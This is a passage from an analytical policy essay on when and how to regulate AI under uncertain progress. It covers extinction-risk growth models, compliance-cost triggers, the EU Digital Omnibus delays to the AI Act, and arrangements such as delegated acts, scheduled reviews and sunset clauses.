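Suppose AI produces growth of 10% a year with a 1% yearly risk of extinction (g/δ = 10), and V starts at 6. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, society should run AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If extra income loses value faster (a curvature of 2 instead of 1, which is a standard assumption), society should stop after four and a half years, with a risk of about 4%. Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI lengthens lives,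 because the benefit, like the risk, is then measured in lives.

The length of time varies roughly ninefold depending on an assumption about how people value money, and better forecasts of AI progress wouldn't remove that difference.

Safety research can also reduce the risk while development waits. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studied two promises a government might make: to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling, and to delay AI milestones by no more than a year so that a rival doesn't take the lead. He based his scenario on judgements by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

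In the scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times more dangerous than the ceiling allows if nobody learned how to make it safer, so safety researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. With all of a company's computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. Development can last 30 months at most, so there is enough time if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. If it is less productive than that, no policy can meet both the danger ceiling and the 30-month limit.

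He proposes doing the safety research first and then catching up, which is possible because computing power keeps growing. If it quadruples in a year, research that would have taken half of a company's computing power takes only an eighth when the company starts a year late. When safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to work, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so these percentages illustrate the trade-off and aren't predictions.

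| Model | How people learn | Can they undo a launch? | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | As time passes | Not always | Adopt slowly at first |
| Gans | By using AI | Sometimes | Generally adopt sooner, especially if it is reversible |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | From a trial | Yes | Test, then approve or withdraw |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Both by scaling and as time passes | No | Limit the speed of scaling |
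| Jones | They already know the risk | No | Stop once the risk outweighs further growth |
| Gan | Through safety research | No | Do the research first, then catch up |

For some products, it is fairly clear which row of the earlier example applies. CV-ranking software suits a trial because an employer can stop using it after a bad year, although rejected applicants don't get that year back. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, so that case suits a check before release.

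The answer can also change as AI improves. An employer that has dismissed its recruiters by year six can't switch off the screening software as easily as it could in year one. A rule that relies on withdrawing bad products may therefore work well at first and badly later.

### Starting a duty when AI can do the compliance work

Legislators can also tie a rule's start date to an event. In *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) propose an "automatability trigger", under which a duty begins only when AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. They present it as a bargain in which people who want regulation agree to wait, and their opponents commit now to accepting it later.

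Their example is a law against exporting the weights of certain AI models without permission. It covers models that cost more than $10 million to train and make it at least 50% more likely that an untrained person could engineer a pathogen, or cut the cost of doing so by half. The law would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test:

- can tell whether a model is covered, with no more than 1% false positives and 1% false negatives
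- is available to every affected company on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model
- produces a summary that a person can easily check.

The numbers are placeholders, but at those prices a test would cost at most 0.1% of what the company spent on training. This trigger limits what any company has to pay, whereas a compute threshold exempts small companies. O'Keefe and Frazier also expect the trigger to encourage companies to build compliance tools, because the tools would have a market as soon as they were good enough.

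The error rates are hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, evaluators would have to try it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and find that it missed none. Nobody has that many, and although evaluators could make variations of a few dangerous models, a test that detected those might still miss a new kind. A 1% rate of false positives may also be too high. If ten models in 1,000 are dangerous, the test would flag about ten harmless models along with them.

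O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that nothing in their sample law forces the Secretary to make a finding, so an administration that opposed the law could delay its effect for years. Companies might be able to delay it too. The developers with the best models are likely the ones that can build the test, and they could avoid the law by keeping the test to themselves or charging $11,000 for it. A deadline for the Secretary's decision would help with the first problem, and public funding for a test would help with the second.

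O'Keefe and Frazier's main defence of waiting is that an AI system too weak to automate compliance is probably also too weak to be very dangerous. This is plausible for risks that grow with general ability, but they accept that some risks may arrive before compliance can be automated. The attacks of autumn 2026 are a warning, because criminals were doing damage with cheap open models while many safety tests still needed human experts. The duties that are hardest to automate, including tests for dangerous capabilities, would also take effect last.

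Even if the trigger works as intended, a low compliance cost doesn't show that a rule has become worthwhile. The invented rule on screening software has a net benefit of €3 million a year after compliance costs of €4 million. Suppose compliance costs fall by 20% a year, with or without the rule, and a trigger delays the rule until they are below €2 million. The rule then starts in year five, and society loses about €16 million of net benefits in the first four years, before discounting.

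The full rule for financial advisers gives the opposite result. It loses €3 million in its first year, when compliance costs €8 million. If only the compliance costs change, and they fall at the same rate, the rule's benefits first exceed its costs in year four. Waiting until then avoids a loss of about €4.5 million. A trigger based on compliance costs helps when those costs are the reason a rule isn't yet worthwhile. Legislators also need an estimate of the harm to know whether that is the case.

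### The Digital Omnibus

The European Union came close to adopting a similar trigger. The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. By late 2025, the technical standards telling companies how to comply were behind schedule, and several governments hadn't appointed the authorities that would enforce the Act. In its Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed delaying the duties until it decided that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available, which could include standards, common specifications and its own guidelines.

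After that decision, companies would have had six months to prepare, or twelve for AI in products. The proposal also set 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the latest start dates for the duties, even if the Commission had decided nothing. This avoided the worst problem with O'Keefe and Frazier's sample, because officials could delay the duties only until a known date. But the proposal didn't define "adequate", and the Commission would have been judging its own guidelines.

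Legislators replaced the trigger with fixed delays in the final law, which has been in force since 27 July 2026, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The new dates are the latest ones from the proposal. This gave companies certainty but removed the chance of an earlier start for the public. That chance was limited, since the Commission would have had to make its decision by early June 2027 to bring forward the duties for uses such as hiring and education.

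The proposal would have delayed the duties until the standards were ready. Now the European Commission is supposed to have the standards and other support ready in time for the duties, and the law requires it to publish some of the guidance by August and September 2027. If the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them unless legislators pass another delay.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels has only gained time. But the delay has a reasonable purpose, because companies that have to guess what a rule means may spend money on the wrong things. Officials could have compared the money saved by avoiding this waste with the protection lost. For the invented screening rule, a 16-month delay forgoes about €4 million of net benefits, while ten years of compliance costs about €34 million.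 The delay would pay for itself if clear standards cut those costs by about an eighth.

Neither version tied the rules to what AI could do. The proposal would have applied them once the paperwork was ready, and the final version sets fixed dates. If METR's trends continue, the longest task that AI can complete will become 5 to 22 times as long in the 16 months from August 2026 to December 2027. Parts of the standards that companies are waiting for could be out of date by the time companies have to follow them.

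The delay also increases the number of systems that escape the duties. A high-risk system already on sale when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are new copies of the same model. (Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) Companies that keep improving their AI will soon lose the exemption. An analyst who assumes fixed capability would predict that exempt systems stay exempt, and would therefore probably underestimate both the rule's cost and the protection it provides.

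### Changing a rule after it starts

Legislators who can't predict AI progress can make a rule easy to change. The AI Act lets the European Commission amend the compute threshold for general-purpose models as algorithms and hardware improve, using a "delegated act", which changes details of a law without passing a new one. The Commission has this power for five years from August 2024, and the term renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council of national governments objects. Either can revoke the power at any time or block a particular change within three months, a period they can extend to six.

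That is fast enough, because if algorithms improve threefold a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by about a quarter in three months, which is a small error for a threshold that is already a rough guide. Deciding which way to move the threshold is harder. Raising it would keep compliance costs down, while lowering it would keep covering models with a particular dangerous ability. Each change has costs and benefits, so the power to update the threshold doesn't remove the need to analyze them. The Commission did not change the threshold when it proposed the Omnibus.

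California gave its officials less power. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", but only the legislature can change them. This protects companies from sudden changes by officials, but a threshold could stay out of date for years if legislators are busy or divided.

Scheduled reviews have the same weakness, because somebody still has to act on the findings. The AI Act requires the Commission to review its list of banned practices every year. Since 2 December 2026, the list has also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The law justifies the addition partly by technological developments since the Act was adopted. However, the ban wasn't in the Commission's proposal for the Omnibus. Legislators added it while amending the Act for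 other reasons. Without that opportunity, the ban might have taken much longer.

A sunset clause puts more pressure on legislators, because the rule ends on a set date unless they renew it. Such a clause suits a duty that AI progress may make pointless, such as filing a report that a regulator's own software could soon produce. It is risky when a rule's benefits arrive late. In Case A, the rule for financial advisers still has a total discounted loss of €0.3 million after three years. Legislators who looked only at that total might let the rule expire, although it had a discounted gain of €2.9 million in the third year and would gain €157 million over ten years.

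A temporary provision in a law can also expire before the duties it relates to begin. For 18 months, the Omnibus lets organisations that already certify products check the high-risk AI in those products while they seek approval under the AI Act. That permission ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for those products begin. If too few organisations have full approval by then, companies may have trouble getting their products checked.

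These arrangements differ most in what happens if officials and legislators do nothing.

| Arrangement | Who has to act | Result if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe and Frazier's sample trigger | Secretary of Commerce | The duty never starts |
| Trigger in the proposed Omnibus | European Commission | The duty starts on the latest date |
| Fixed date in the final Omnibus | Nobody | The duty starts, whatever AI can do by then |
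| EU power over the compute threshold | European Commission | The threshold stays the same as algorithms improve |
| California's yearly recommendations | Department of Technology, then the legislature | The definitions stay the same |
| Scheduled review | The reviewer, then usually the legislature | The rule continues unchanged |
| Sunset clause | Legislature | The rule ends |

Inaction is common, so an analyst should include it as one of the possible futures. If the harm can't be undone, it is safer for the protection to stay in place if no one acts. If a duty is costly and the harms are reversible, an expiry date may be better.

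Legislators can also combine triggers. The pathogen law could start when a cheap test exists, when a government laboratory finds a model with the dangerous ability, or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. Companies would still have a reason to build the test, since they would need one by the fixed date. To delay the law, an official would have to both ignore the test and suppress the laboratory's finding, and even then the law would start on the fixed date.
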